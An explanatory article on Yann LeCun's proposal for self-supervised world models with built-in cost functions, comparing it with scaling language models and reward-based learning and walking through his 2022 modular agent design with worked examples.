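# Self-supervised world models with built-in objectives: LeCun's third route to human-level AI

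## Basic ideas and the two rejected routes

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2016 that human-level AI needs a model of how the world works, learned mostly by watching. A machine with such a model would choose its actions by predicting their results and picking the ones that best satisfy objectives its designers built in. LeCun contrasts this plan with two better-known routes, scaling up systems that predict text and training agents mainly by reward. He claims his plan would make AI controllable by design.

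The fullest statement of the idea is LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he published while working at Meta and New York University. He writes that almost all of its parts come from earlier work in fields such as control engineering, cognitive science and machine learning, and that his proposal is a way to fit them together. He starts by comparing machines with people. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. According to an early public sketch of the idea, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the best self-driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples plus millions of simulated trials, and still drive less reliably. LeCun argues that the teenager already has a good grasp of how objects move before the first lesson, and can foresee that a car going too fast through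 a bend will skid. He asks how a machine could acquire the same background knowledge.

### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

Self-supervised learning means training a system to predict some parts of its input from other parts. For example, the system might predict the last word of a sentence from the words before it, or the second half of a video clip from the first. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so people don't have to label the data, and the training set can include a large share of the text or video on the internet.

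Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. For example, a car might gain a point for every metre it stays on the road and lose a hundred when it skids off. In model-free RL, the car enters bends at different speeds, and training adjusts its policy, the function that maps the current state directly to an action, towards whatever scored well. LeCun thinks such a system may need thousands of trials before it slows down for turns. In model-based RL, the car also learns a model that predicts what follows from each action, so it can learn mostly from predicted accidents and have few real ones.

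An autoregressive language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), predicting each from those before it. Given "The cheese is in the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, say "fridge", adds it to the text and repeats. Its training is self-supervised, and it is a generative model, which here means that it predicts the data themselves, such as words or pixels. This is manageable for text because a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, fully describes the model's uncertainty about the next token. With the vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the list has 50,257 entries. Nobody can write out such a list for the next frame of a video. A generative video model also has to predict the colour of every pixel, including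 those in the leaves of roadside trees, although Meta AI points out that a driver doesn't need to predict that detail.

An encoder network can throw such detail away. It turns an input into a vector of numbers, called a representation. A useful representation of a street might record where the cars are and how fast they are moving but leave out the leaves. LeCun wants machines to predict representations of this kind.

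### World models and planning

A world model, as LeCun uses the term, is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. In symbols, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where s is the state, a the action and t the time step. For example, if a car is doing 80 km/h fifty metres from a bend and the action is to brake hard, the model might predict that one second later the car will be doing 60 km/h thirty metres from the bend.

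Choosing actions with such a model also requires a cost, a number C(s) that is high for bad states, and a procedure for searching among actions. LeCun takes the procedure from control engineering, where it is called model-predictive control (MPC) and where predictive models have been used since the 1950s. The controller proposes a sequence of actions and runs the world model forward to predict the resulting states. It adds up the costs of those states, F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), and looks for another sequence with a lower total. Once it has found a good one, it carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again.

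Suppose the cost is 100 for a skid and 1 for every second lost. The model predicts that holding speed through the bend will cause a skid, for a cost of 100. Stopping loses thirty seconds, for a cost of 30, and gentle braking loses two seconds, for a cost of 2. The controller therefore begins to brake gently, then measures the road again a moment later because the bend may be tighter than the model predicted. LeCun adds learning to this textbook method by training the world model and part of the cost function on data.

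A policy would go from "bend ahead, 80 km/h" to "brake" without predicting anything. This takes much less computation, but how well it works depends on how well training has prepared the policy for similar bends.

### The scaling case

People who expect scale to be enough argue from what a network must learn to predict well. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes a network learning to predict English, with its error measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies reduces it to about 5, and learning spelling and vocabulary reduces it to between 3 and 4. The network then learns associations between words, such as that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely to appear nearby. At about 2 bits it produces meaningful sentences, such as "Jefferson was President after Washington", though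 it sometimes reverses the order of the presidents.

From there on, small reductions in error reflect important new abilities. A network that has mastered gendered pronouns will write that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, while one that guesses at random will write "he" half the time. The difference in error is less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes about whether a character is still alive, or whether ice cream in a freezer melts, add far less to the error. People reach roughly 0.7 bits per character on the same task. The argument is that closing the remaining gap requires causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives, since nothing simpler will predict those last words correctly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding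 the reality that produced it.

The argument shows only that a near-perfect predictor of text would need these abilities, not that any feasible training run would produce one. Branwen concedes this, and says the approach could have failed because too little text existed, because models went on absorbing surface facts, or because the architecture stopped improving. The case therefore depends heavily on measurements of how error falls as models grow.

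Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the prediction error, or loss, follows a power law. With ample data, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the model multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so halving the loss takes some nine thousand times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates these laws and describes them as laws of diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the upper end but noted that it must flatten eventually.

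A fall in loss matters only if it brings useful abilities. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. The power law held, with slight deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. The team gave GPT-3 each task only as text, typically an instruction or 10 to 100 worked examples, without adjusting its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best system trained specially for the test scored 68.0%, even though it could search a large collection of documents and GPT-3 could not. Larger models often benefited more from examples, which suggested that the ability to pick up a task from its description grew with model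 size. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

LeCun cites this paper for the view that researchers merely need to scale such models up, but the paper does not support it. Brown and colleagues write that scaling pure self-supervised prediction will probably hit limits, because the training objective treats every token as equally important and text alone leaves out much about the physical world. They suggest learning objectives from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images. The strong thesis that ever larger networks of a simple kind will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour by themselves comes from Branwen's essay.

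LeCun rejects the language-model route because, he argues, prediction over a finite vocabulary does not carry over to video, and language models cannot search for a good course of action.

### The reward-first case

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent obtain reward in its environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. On this view, perception, memory and social intelligence do not need separate goals, because pursuing a single goal in a sufficiently demanding environment requires all of them.

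"Reward is Enough", a paper from DeepMind, distinguishes this from the trivial claim that one can obtain almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a reward each time a system names an object correctly. The paper argues that abilities arise as by-products of pursuing a different and possibly very simple reward. Its extreme case is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do well, the agent would have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and perhaps found a company. The paper's real example is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in the game of Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and when to play safe, which earlier researchers had tried to engineer one by one. However, Go is a small and fully specified world, and the paper acknowledges that extending the claim to the natural world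 is a conjecture.

Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction cannot be enough, because it helps an agent understand its experience but supplies no principle for choosing actions. They add that a fixed body of data cannot contain solutions that nobody has found yet. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

LeCun accepts the first of these points, which is why his design has a cost as well as a world model. He objects to reward as a training signal because a single number at the end of a trial carries hardly any information, so an agent that learns from nothing else needs an enormous number of trials. Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They offer no guarantee about how quickly their agents would learn, but reply that an agent may use other signals on the way to reward, including predictions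 of what it will observe next. LeCun thinks this reply concedes his point. He argues that if a system sets most of its parameters by predicting observations, reward plays only a minor part in its learning. The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, since both sides can accept an agent that has a learned model and a number to optimise. They differ over whether the agent learns mostly from prediction or from that number, and over where the number comes from.

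*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) raises a separate objection, disputing that a single number is an adequate target for a system that people want to keep in line with their values. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can express weighted combinations of goals. The objection also applies to LeCun, whose cost function adds its terms into one total, although the terms remain separately written down.

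### The two routes in late 2026

By late 2026 the two routes have merged in practice: developers of the leading systems train a network to predict text and then train it further with RL. In an early version of the second step, which Sutskever described to Patel in 2023, people's judgements trained a reward function, which then graded the model's output automatically. Branwen had asked in 2020 whether the field would end up with giant networks, trained on text, video and robot data, at the core of agents that learn and plan across thousands of tasks such as coding. A note added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." The success of these hybrids vindicates neither thesis in its pure form, since each supplies something the other lacks. Sutskever has shifted; when Patel interviewed him again for *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that current models generalise dramatically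 worse than people do. LeCun remains outside the consensus. He has left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald story, he granted that they excel at programming and mathematics but said that fully self-driving cars, and robots that can do a job without being trained for it, are still missing.

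### Where the goal sits

The choice of route also affects how much control designers have over a system's goals. For example, a designer might want a household robot to clean the kitchen but never reach across a lit stove.

With a pure text predictor in charge, the designer writes both wishes into the prompt, and the network continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely. The instruction is one more input, and no separate component stores it and checks the outcome against it. In a small example of what can go wrong, Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 pairs of poor and corrected English sentences and left it to continue the pattern. In one case it corrected the grammar but also dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. The examples had not ruled out such a change. GPT-3 performed many tasks from a prompt alone, so LeCun's claim that it is "essentially impossible"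 to give such models a goal on the fly is too strong. But the goal must take the form of a prediction problem, and its effect depends on everything else the network has learned.

An RL designer would write a reward that gives points for clean surfaces and a heavy penalty for reaching across the flame. In the standard setting this reward is part of the environment, and the agent can only sample it by acting. Training shapes a policy that tends to score well, but once training ends the policy runs without using the reward. If no stove was ever lit during training, the penalty has had no effect on the policy. Skilful behaviour is also weak evidence about the goal. Silver and colleagues themselves say that many different rewards produce much the same abilities, so a competent robot might be pursuing any of several goals. The hybrid systems of 2026 have this problem in both the prompt, which contains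 the task, and the weights, which carry whatever dispositions RL has left there.

In LeCun's design, the goal is a separate module inside the agent. For example, the designers can write a cost term that is high whenever a robot's arm is over a flame, and the planner applies it to predicted states before the robot moves. They can change the term without retraining the world model. Learning cannot change the hard-wired part of the cost, a restriction LeCun considers necessary to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He prefers writing an objective to programming the behaviour directly, partly because it is less work and partly because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when circumstances change.

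This gives designers a definite place to put a goal and to look for it afterwards, but the arrangement still depends on learned parts. The cost is computed from the robot's representation of the kitchen, so if lit and unlit stoves are represented the same way, the cost will not depend on whether a stove is lit. Planning is also slow, so LeCun allows the agent to train a policy that imitates the planner's choices and to act on that policy when speed matters. The robot then acts without computing the cost, and its goal is again encoded in the weights of a learned policy.

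## The cake argument for self-supervised learning

LeCun made his best-known case for learning by prediction in a 2016 keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the version quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said that if intelligence is a cake, the bulk of it is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is reinforcement learning. LeCun used "unsupervised learning" to mean what he now calls self-supervised learning. Supervised learning trains a system on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "car" or "plane". The proportions of the cake represent amounts of information.

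### Counting the bits

LeCun compared the three kinds of learning by how much information the machine has to predict. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, the amount is a few bits for some samples when the machine predicts a reward, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample when it predicts a label, and millions of bits per sample when it predicts video.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and simple cases give numbers of about this size. Naming one of a thousand categories takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. A small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 1.6 million bits. A win or a loss carries at most 1 bit on average, and less when one outcome is rare. If an agent succeeds in one trial out of a thousand, each result carries about 0.01 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain.

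The argument also needs a premise about network size. LeCun held that the number of samples a large network needs depends on how much information it has to predict. The data have to determine the network's parameters, and at a hundredth of a bit per trial, that would take an absurd number of trials.

To show how large the shortage would be for a brain, LeCun quoted an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had posted on Reddit in 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections whose strengths change during learning, and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Experience would therefore have to supply 100,000 constraints per second to provide one for each synapse. If one bit counts as one constraint, a teacher who named an object every second, out of a thousand possible names, would supply 10 bits per second, which is ten thousand times too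 few. One bit of reward per second would be 100,000 times too few. Hinton concluded that only perception, including the sense of one's own body, could supply enough.

The estimate makes the doubtful assumption that experience has to set every synapse separately. Many different settings of a network may work equally well, and brains don't start from nothing. *Neocortical plasticity* (2019), a paper that quotes the cake analogy, points out that evolution has had millions of years to shape the sense organs so that the neocortex can make sense of their signals. Evolution can't have specified the synapses one by one, since the three billion or so letters of the human genome hold only about 6 × 10⁹ bits. But it could supply wiring rules that leave much less for experience to settle. Even if the true requirement were a thousand times smaller, at 100 constraints per second, a reward every second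 would still fall short by a factor of 100. The estimate is therefore good evidence that reward alone could not train a network of that size from scratch. It is harder to say how much of the perceptual signal is worth learning.

### Whether more bits are better

LeCun saw this difficulty himself. Below the millions of bits for video he added "But these are unreliable bits!"

Some of these bits are unpredictable. Television static is the extreme case. Each frame carries more information than a street scene of the same size, because no part of it helps to predict another, and a network would learn nothing useful from training on it. Other bits are predictable but hardly matter, such as those describing a cloud. A distant traffic light might occupy only a few dozen pixels, and an objective that averages the error over all pixels gives it no more weight than a patch of cloud the same size. A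 penalty for running the light carries very little information, but all of it concerns something the driver needs to know. Branwen's figures for text follow the same pattern, since mistakes about who is alive or what melts barely change the average error.

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports a small test of this point. The researchers trained agents to pick the odd one out. Training the agents to reconstruct their input as well gave them substantially more supervision at every step, but they still failed to learn the tasks. Agents that received explanations highlighting the task's structure did learn, with or without reconstruction. There were only two runs per condition without reconstruction. Odd-one-out puzzles also depend on relations between objects, which reconstruction does nothing to single out, so the result might not carry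 over to driving.

The proportions of the cake are at best an estimate of how much of the information in a trained network comes from each kind of training. They don't show which kind most affects the network's behavior, and a few bits of well-chosen reward could affect it more than millions of bits about details such as clouds.

### A cake with many cherries

LeCun kept reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake, but his practical complaint was that learning from reward takes too many trials. He listed examples in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019), the slides of a later talk. On Atari games, an agent needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes. AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft, needed 200 years of play, and OpenAI's system for solving a Rubik's cube with one robot hand needed 10,000 years of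 simulation. Games can run faster than real time on many machines at once, but the real world can't, and a mistake there can be fatal.

Researchers in reinforcement learning replied that reward need not be so scarce. DeepMind's *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) had already described an agent that pursued many invented rewards, besides the real one, for controlling features of what it sensed. Its representation therefore kept developing when no real reward arrived. DeepMind researchers answered LeCun's slide with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. According to Synced, Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and joked that he preferred a cake with a lot of cherries because he liked reinforcement learning.

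Abbeel's example was hindsight experience replay, a method he had helped to develop. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little or nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and the new method also trains on the shot as if the net had been there.

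The method gives the policy a goal as well as the current state. After an attempt, the program stores each step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it actually reached, and recomputes the reward for the second copy. Changing the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

The team's simplest test used a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent scores −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that relies on reaching the target by chance will almost never see a success. With four bits, an attempt might start at 0000, aim for 1111 and end at 0110, scoring −1 throughout. Hindsight replay reuses that attempt with 0110 as the target, so the last step succeeds and the record shows how to get from 0000 to 0110. Over many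 replays, the network can learn to reach targets it has never reached before. The standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, while the version with hindsight replay solved rows of up to 50.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the arm succeeded. The algorithm solved none of the three tasks without hindsight replay, but did all of them almost perfectly once it was added. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, then in all five after the team retrained it with small random errors in its observations.

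They also tried rewards based on the distance between object and target, which carry more information per step than a reward that only marks success or failure. Every agent trained this way failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay, and some learned not to touch the box. This is further evidence against judging a training signal by its number of bits.

Abbeel's reply shows that reinforcement learning is not always limited to "a few bits for some samples." But it weakens the cake argument less than the joke suggests, because the additional signal comes from the agent's observations. The designers write a rule for checking whether a state meets a goal, and the method takes the goal from the record of where the puck went. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes the result as learning the dynamics of the environment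 whether or not the agent completed its task, which is close to what LeCun wants from a world model.

The robot arm also started with knowledge that LeCun wants machines to learn for themselves. The simulator gave it the exact positions of objects, and on the physical robot a separately trained network located the box in the camera image. Relabelling suits only tasks in which the result of a failed attempt could have been a sensible goal. For example, relabelling a lost game of Go as a successful attempt to lose probably teaches little about winning. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) still presents the method as a remedy for sparse reward.

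### Blurred futures and adversarial networks

When LeCun gave his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, the largest layer of the cake did not yet work for video. He wrote in the abstract that the main technical difficulty was that the world is only partly predictable. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) had trained networks to predict the next frame from the previous four, assuming that better predictions would require better internal representations. The usual training objective, squared error, produced blurred pictures.

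A network trained to minimise squared error makes blurry predictions because it averages the possible outcomes. Suppose a pixel will be either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. Predicting 0 or 1 gives an expected squared error of ½, since the guess is wrong half the time. Predicting 0.5 always gives an error of ¼, so the network learns to predict grey, a value that never occurs. Similarly, if a car may turn left or right, the predicted frame shows a faint car on each side. The blur gets worse the further ahead the network predicts.

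To fix this, they tried adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014 with generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network generates frames, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. An average of two futures looks like neither, so the discriminator easily rejects it, and the generator has to produce one plausible future instead. Because adversarial training was unstable by itself, the team kept squared error in the objective.

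On the moving parts of 378 test clips, the network trained on squared error scored 27.6 decibels, where higher is better. Repeating the last frame scored 28.6. Adversarial training raised the network's score to 30.6, although that network had also had some additional training on larger patches of video. Adding a term that penalised blurred edges brought it to 31.5. A conventional method that estimates motion in the picture and extends it scored 31.6, and only a network trained further on clips from the test collection did better, at 32.0. The pictures were sharper, but beating extrapolated motion by 0.4 decibels when predicting one frame ahead is weak evidence that the network had learned how the world works.

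LeCun was still enthusiastic about adversarial training. In a question-and-answer session that year, excerpted in KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016), he called it the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. In the January 2017 slides, where he also proposed a hard-wired "safeguard" objective, he described GANs as "extremely promising" but admitted that video prediction was far from solved. The blog post *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments* (2016) strongly endorses his motivation but disputes that adversarial training would get him very far.

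The blogger's doubt proved justified. By October 2019 LeCun had put a question mark after a slide title that called adversarial training the key to prediction under uncertainty. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), he and his colleague Ishan Misra wrote that methods of this type are very inefficient to train. The discriminator learns by rejecting wrong images, and an image can be wrong in far too many ways for the generator to cover. They added that techniques for representing the probabilities of all possible next frames may never exist. LeCun later advised researchers to abandon generative models.

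### Text pretraining and the cake

In February 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" on the cake slide but left the quantities unchanged. He and Misra later explained that the old word wrongly suggested learning without any supervision, when the method uses far more feedback than labels or rewards provide.

By then the approach was working for text. Developers trained networks such as Google's BERT (2018) to fill in missing words in large unlabelled text collections, then adjusted them for a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. The first step is the cake and the second is the icing. Reinforcement learning, the cherry, was added later. In his 2019 slides, LeCun wrote "works great!" beside the text example and "works so-so" beside the one for images.

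This success supports the order of the layers, but it fits the bits argument poorly. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits, so a thousand-token passage carries at most about 16,000 bits, a hundredth of the small video frame above. If success depended only on information per sample, video should have worked first. Text did better partly because uncertainty about the next token is easy to express, and probably also because people had already chosen the words to convey something, so less of the signal was noise.

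The cake argument also strengthened a route that LeCun rejected. Synced reported that when he changed the slide in 2019, he said that the future was "self-supervised learning with massive amounts of data and very large networks". That is a fair description of GPT-3, which OpenAI published the following year. People who expected scaled-up language models to reach human-level intelligence could accept every layer of the cake and use text for the bottom one, self-supervised learning. LeCun has to answer them with his separate objections to language models.

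Progress on images also complicated the argument. Meta AI reported that SEER, a billion-parameter network, had learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures and, after training with labels, correctly named the main object in 84.2% of images on ImageNet, a standard test. SEER learned by giving similar pictures similar representations, without predicting pixels. Filling in gaps then began to work for still images too. Quanta Magazine (2022) describes a system from late 2021 that learns with almost three-quarters of each picture hidden. LeCun preferred to work with representations. But the "millions of bits" in his 2016 argument were mainly pixel values, so the kind of system he now favours deliberately discards most of the information he had counted in its favour.

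## The 2022 design: modules, costs and planning

The cake argument is about how a machine should learn and doesn't cover what the machine would do with its knowledge. LeCun's 2022 position paper addresses this by proposing a design for a complete agent. A module called the configurator sets up six other parts for the task at hand: perception, a world model, an intrinsic cost, a critic, a short-term memory and an actor. LeCun expected the design's problems to take many years to solve.

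### The parts of the agent

An encoder network handles perception. Most of what a camera picks up doesn't matter for any one task, so the configurator adjusts perception to extract what does. For a household robot carrying a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, that includes the positions of the bottle and the door.

Besides predicting the results of actions, the world model fills in what the sensors miss, such as the part of the table behind a chair. When the future is uncertain, the model takes an extra input called a latent variable, which stands for something the robot can't observe. If a person is walking towards the robot, the model might predict that they will pass on the left for one value of the variable and on the right for another. LeCun considers designing and training the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

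LeCun proposes one world model that the configurator adjusts for each task, instead of a separate model for every skill. What a robot learns about pushing chairs can then help it push doors. But an agent with only one world model can plan only one task at a time. LeCun speculates that people have the same limit for the same reason.

The intrinsic cost is the hard-wired part of the cost and measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". For a robot, it might rise with dangerous heat, excessive force on a joint or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that reward curiosity or make human company attractive. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of notes from LeCun's lectures on the design, uses changes in the critic to represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

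The short-term memory records past, present and predicted states together with their intrinsic costs. It could also hold the state of the world as separate entries, such as one each for a bottle, the kitchen and the dining room. When the robot moves the bottle from one room to the other, the agent rewrites those three entries and leaves the rest alone. To look something up, the agent compares a query with the key attached to each entry and gets back an average of the stored values, weighted toward the best matches.

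The actor proposes actions, searches for better ones and sends the result to the motors. It also tries different values of the latent variables, because a good plan has to work whether a person passes on the left or the right.

### Adding up the costs

The cost of a state s is the sum of an intrinsic part and a trainable part, which is the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

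TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each IC term is a built-in drive, such as avoiding heat, and each TC term is something the critic has learned to predict or a subgoal it has learned to measure. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can concentrate on different things at different times.

So only part of the "immutable" intrinsic cost is fixed. Learning can't alter the function that measures heat, but the configurator could still switch off the robot's aversion to heat by setting that function's weight to zero. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic weights could make the agent's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control, and he would leave the more flexible adjustments to the critic.

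The critic learns from the agent's own records. Each record contains a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. During training, the critic retrieves an old state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error

(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))².

For example, at ten o'clock the robot is far from its charger with 15% of its battery left, and its intrinsic cost is 0. At half past ten the battery is flat and the cost is 50. If the critic predicted 5 for the earlier state, the squared error is 45², or 2,025, and training raises the prediction. The next time the robot is in a similar state, the critic assigns it a high cost half an hour before the battery would run out. Even a planner that looks only one minute ahead can then keep the robot from losing power. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's predictions to fear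 or elation.

LeCun notes that this resembles the way some RL methods train their critics, and that a more elaborate version could predict a sum of future costs, with distant ones counting for less. One weakness of the method is that the records reflect the agent's past behaviour, so they overstate the danger of a low battery if the robot has since learned to recharge itself. Another is that errors in the world model can pass into the critic if the memory includes states the agent only imagined, which LeCun allows.

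### Acting with and without a plan

The agent has two ways of choosing an action, which LeCun names Mode-1 and Mode-2 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, a policy A picks the action a[0] directly from the current state s[0], without planning, so a[0] = A(s[0]). The agent can still improve its world model in this mode by predicting the next state and comparing the prediction with what happens.

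Mode-2 is model-predictive control. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model simulates them, and the cost module scores the results. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, stores the states and costs in memory, and then plans again.

Suppose a legged robot is standing on tile 0 of a straight row of tiles and has to reach tile 3, but tile 2 is dangerously hot. At each step it can wait (a = 0), move forward one tile (a = 1), or stride two tiles without touching the one between (a = 2). The world model is Pred(s, a) = s + a, where s is the tile number. The intrinsic term IC₁ is 1 on the hot tile and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of 10. The critic's term TC₁ is the number of tiles still to go, with a weight of 1. The total cost is therefore 2 on tile 1, 10 + 1 = 11 on tile 2, and 0 on tile 3. The actor proposes three action sequences.

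| Actions | Predicted tiles | Cost of each state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 3 | 11 + 0 + 0 | 11 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

The third sequence has the lowest total, so the robot moves forward one tile and then plans again. If its foot slips and leaves it on tile 0, the next plan starts there.

The robot's choice depends on the weights as well as the cost terms. If the configurator cut the weight on heat from 10 to 0.5, the second sequence's cost would fall to 1.5 and the robot would step on the hot tile. Any weight below 1 would have the same effect.

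With three possible actions and three steps there are 27 sequences, and the robot could check them all. With twenty steps there are about 3.5 billion, so the actor needs a way to improve a plan without trying every alternative.

### Why gradients reach the actions

LeCun's preferred method uses the gradient of the cost, which measures how much the total cost would change if each action changed slightly. The actor can then adjust all the actions at once in the direction that reduces the total.

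Suppose a wheeled robot at 0 is planning two moves, a[0] and a[1], to reach 3 metres. The cost is the square of the remaining distance, F = (3 − a[0] − a[1])². If both moves are 1 metre, the robot would end at 2 metres and F is 1. The derivative of F with respect to either move is −2(3 − 2) = −2, so making a move longer lowers the cost. Subtracting 0.1 times the derivative from each move lengthens both to 1.2 metres. The robot would then end at 2.4 metres, and F falls to 0.36. A second adjustment, also made before the robot moves, lowers F to about 0.13.

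The actor can do the same with neural networks because every step from action to cost is a function with known derivatives. The world model predicts a state from the action, and the cost module turns that state into a number. The actor then applies the chain rule backwards from that number to find how each action affects it. Training a network normally uses the same computation to change the network's parameters, but here the actor changes the actions and leaves the parameters fixed.

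In the real world, an action affects the cost through the wheels, the floor and the camera. The agent has no formula for the floor, so it can't calculate a derivative through it. To estimate the gradient, it would have to change one motor command slightly, carry out the whole sequence, see how the cost changed, and repeat this for every command. With a hundred commands, a single estimate would take about a hundred runs, some of which might damage the robot. LeCun says classical policy-gradient RL has to work this way, by acting repeatedly with small variations.

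This is why he describes the design as closer to optimal control than to RL. Optimal control is the branch of engineering that model-predictive control comes from. The agent has access to its cost function and can apply it to predicted states, whereas an RL agent usually has to sample its reward from the environment. Dawid and LeCun distinguish the design from RL for the same reason. They also distinguish it from classical control, because the agent learns its world model rather than using equations written by an engineer.

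The design differs from RL in degree, not in kind. Only the intrinsic cost is known in advance, and the agent must learn the critic from experience. LeCun acknowledges that actor-critic methods in RL also train a network to give a differentiable estimate of future reward. The more the planner relies on its critic, the closer the design comes to model-based RL.

### Turning plans into habits

Because Mode-2 is slow and occupies the only world model, LeCun wants the agent to train a policy to imitate its plans. The agent plans to find the best action ǎ[t] for each state s[t], then adjusts the policy to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), a measure of the difference between the planner's action and the policy's. The tile robot's planner would supply examples such as "on tile 0, move one" and "on tile 1, move two". After enough examples, the policy can produce the action in one step.

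An agent could run many such policies at once while using its world model for something unfamiliar. A policy can also give the planner a first guess to improve. This saves less computation than following the policy directly, but the agent still checks the plan against its current costs. If tile 1 became hot as well, an agent following a policy trained earlier would still step on it, while a planner that started from the policy's suggestion could reject that step.

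### What the design leaves open

When Meta AI previewed the design in February 2022, it said it had not yet defined how to train the critic, build the configurator or use the short-term memory. By June LeCun had a training rule for the critic, but the other two problems remained. He added that he had not settled how the actor should search for plans, and he left open whether a world model with several levels of abstraction could be trained from video.

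LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part. Its most important job is to break a task into subgoals and set the costs for each. To get to work, for example, a person might go to the station and catch a train. Going to the station means leaving the house, which means standing up and walking to the door, and so on down to individual muscle movements. He doesn't explain how the configurator could learn to find such a sequence of subgoals.

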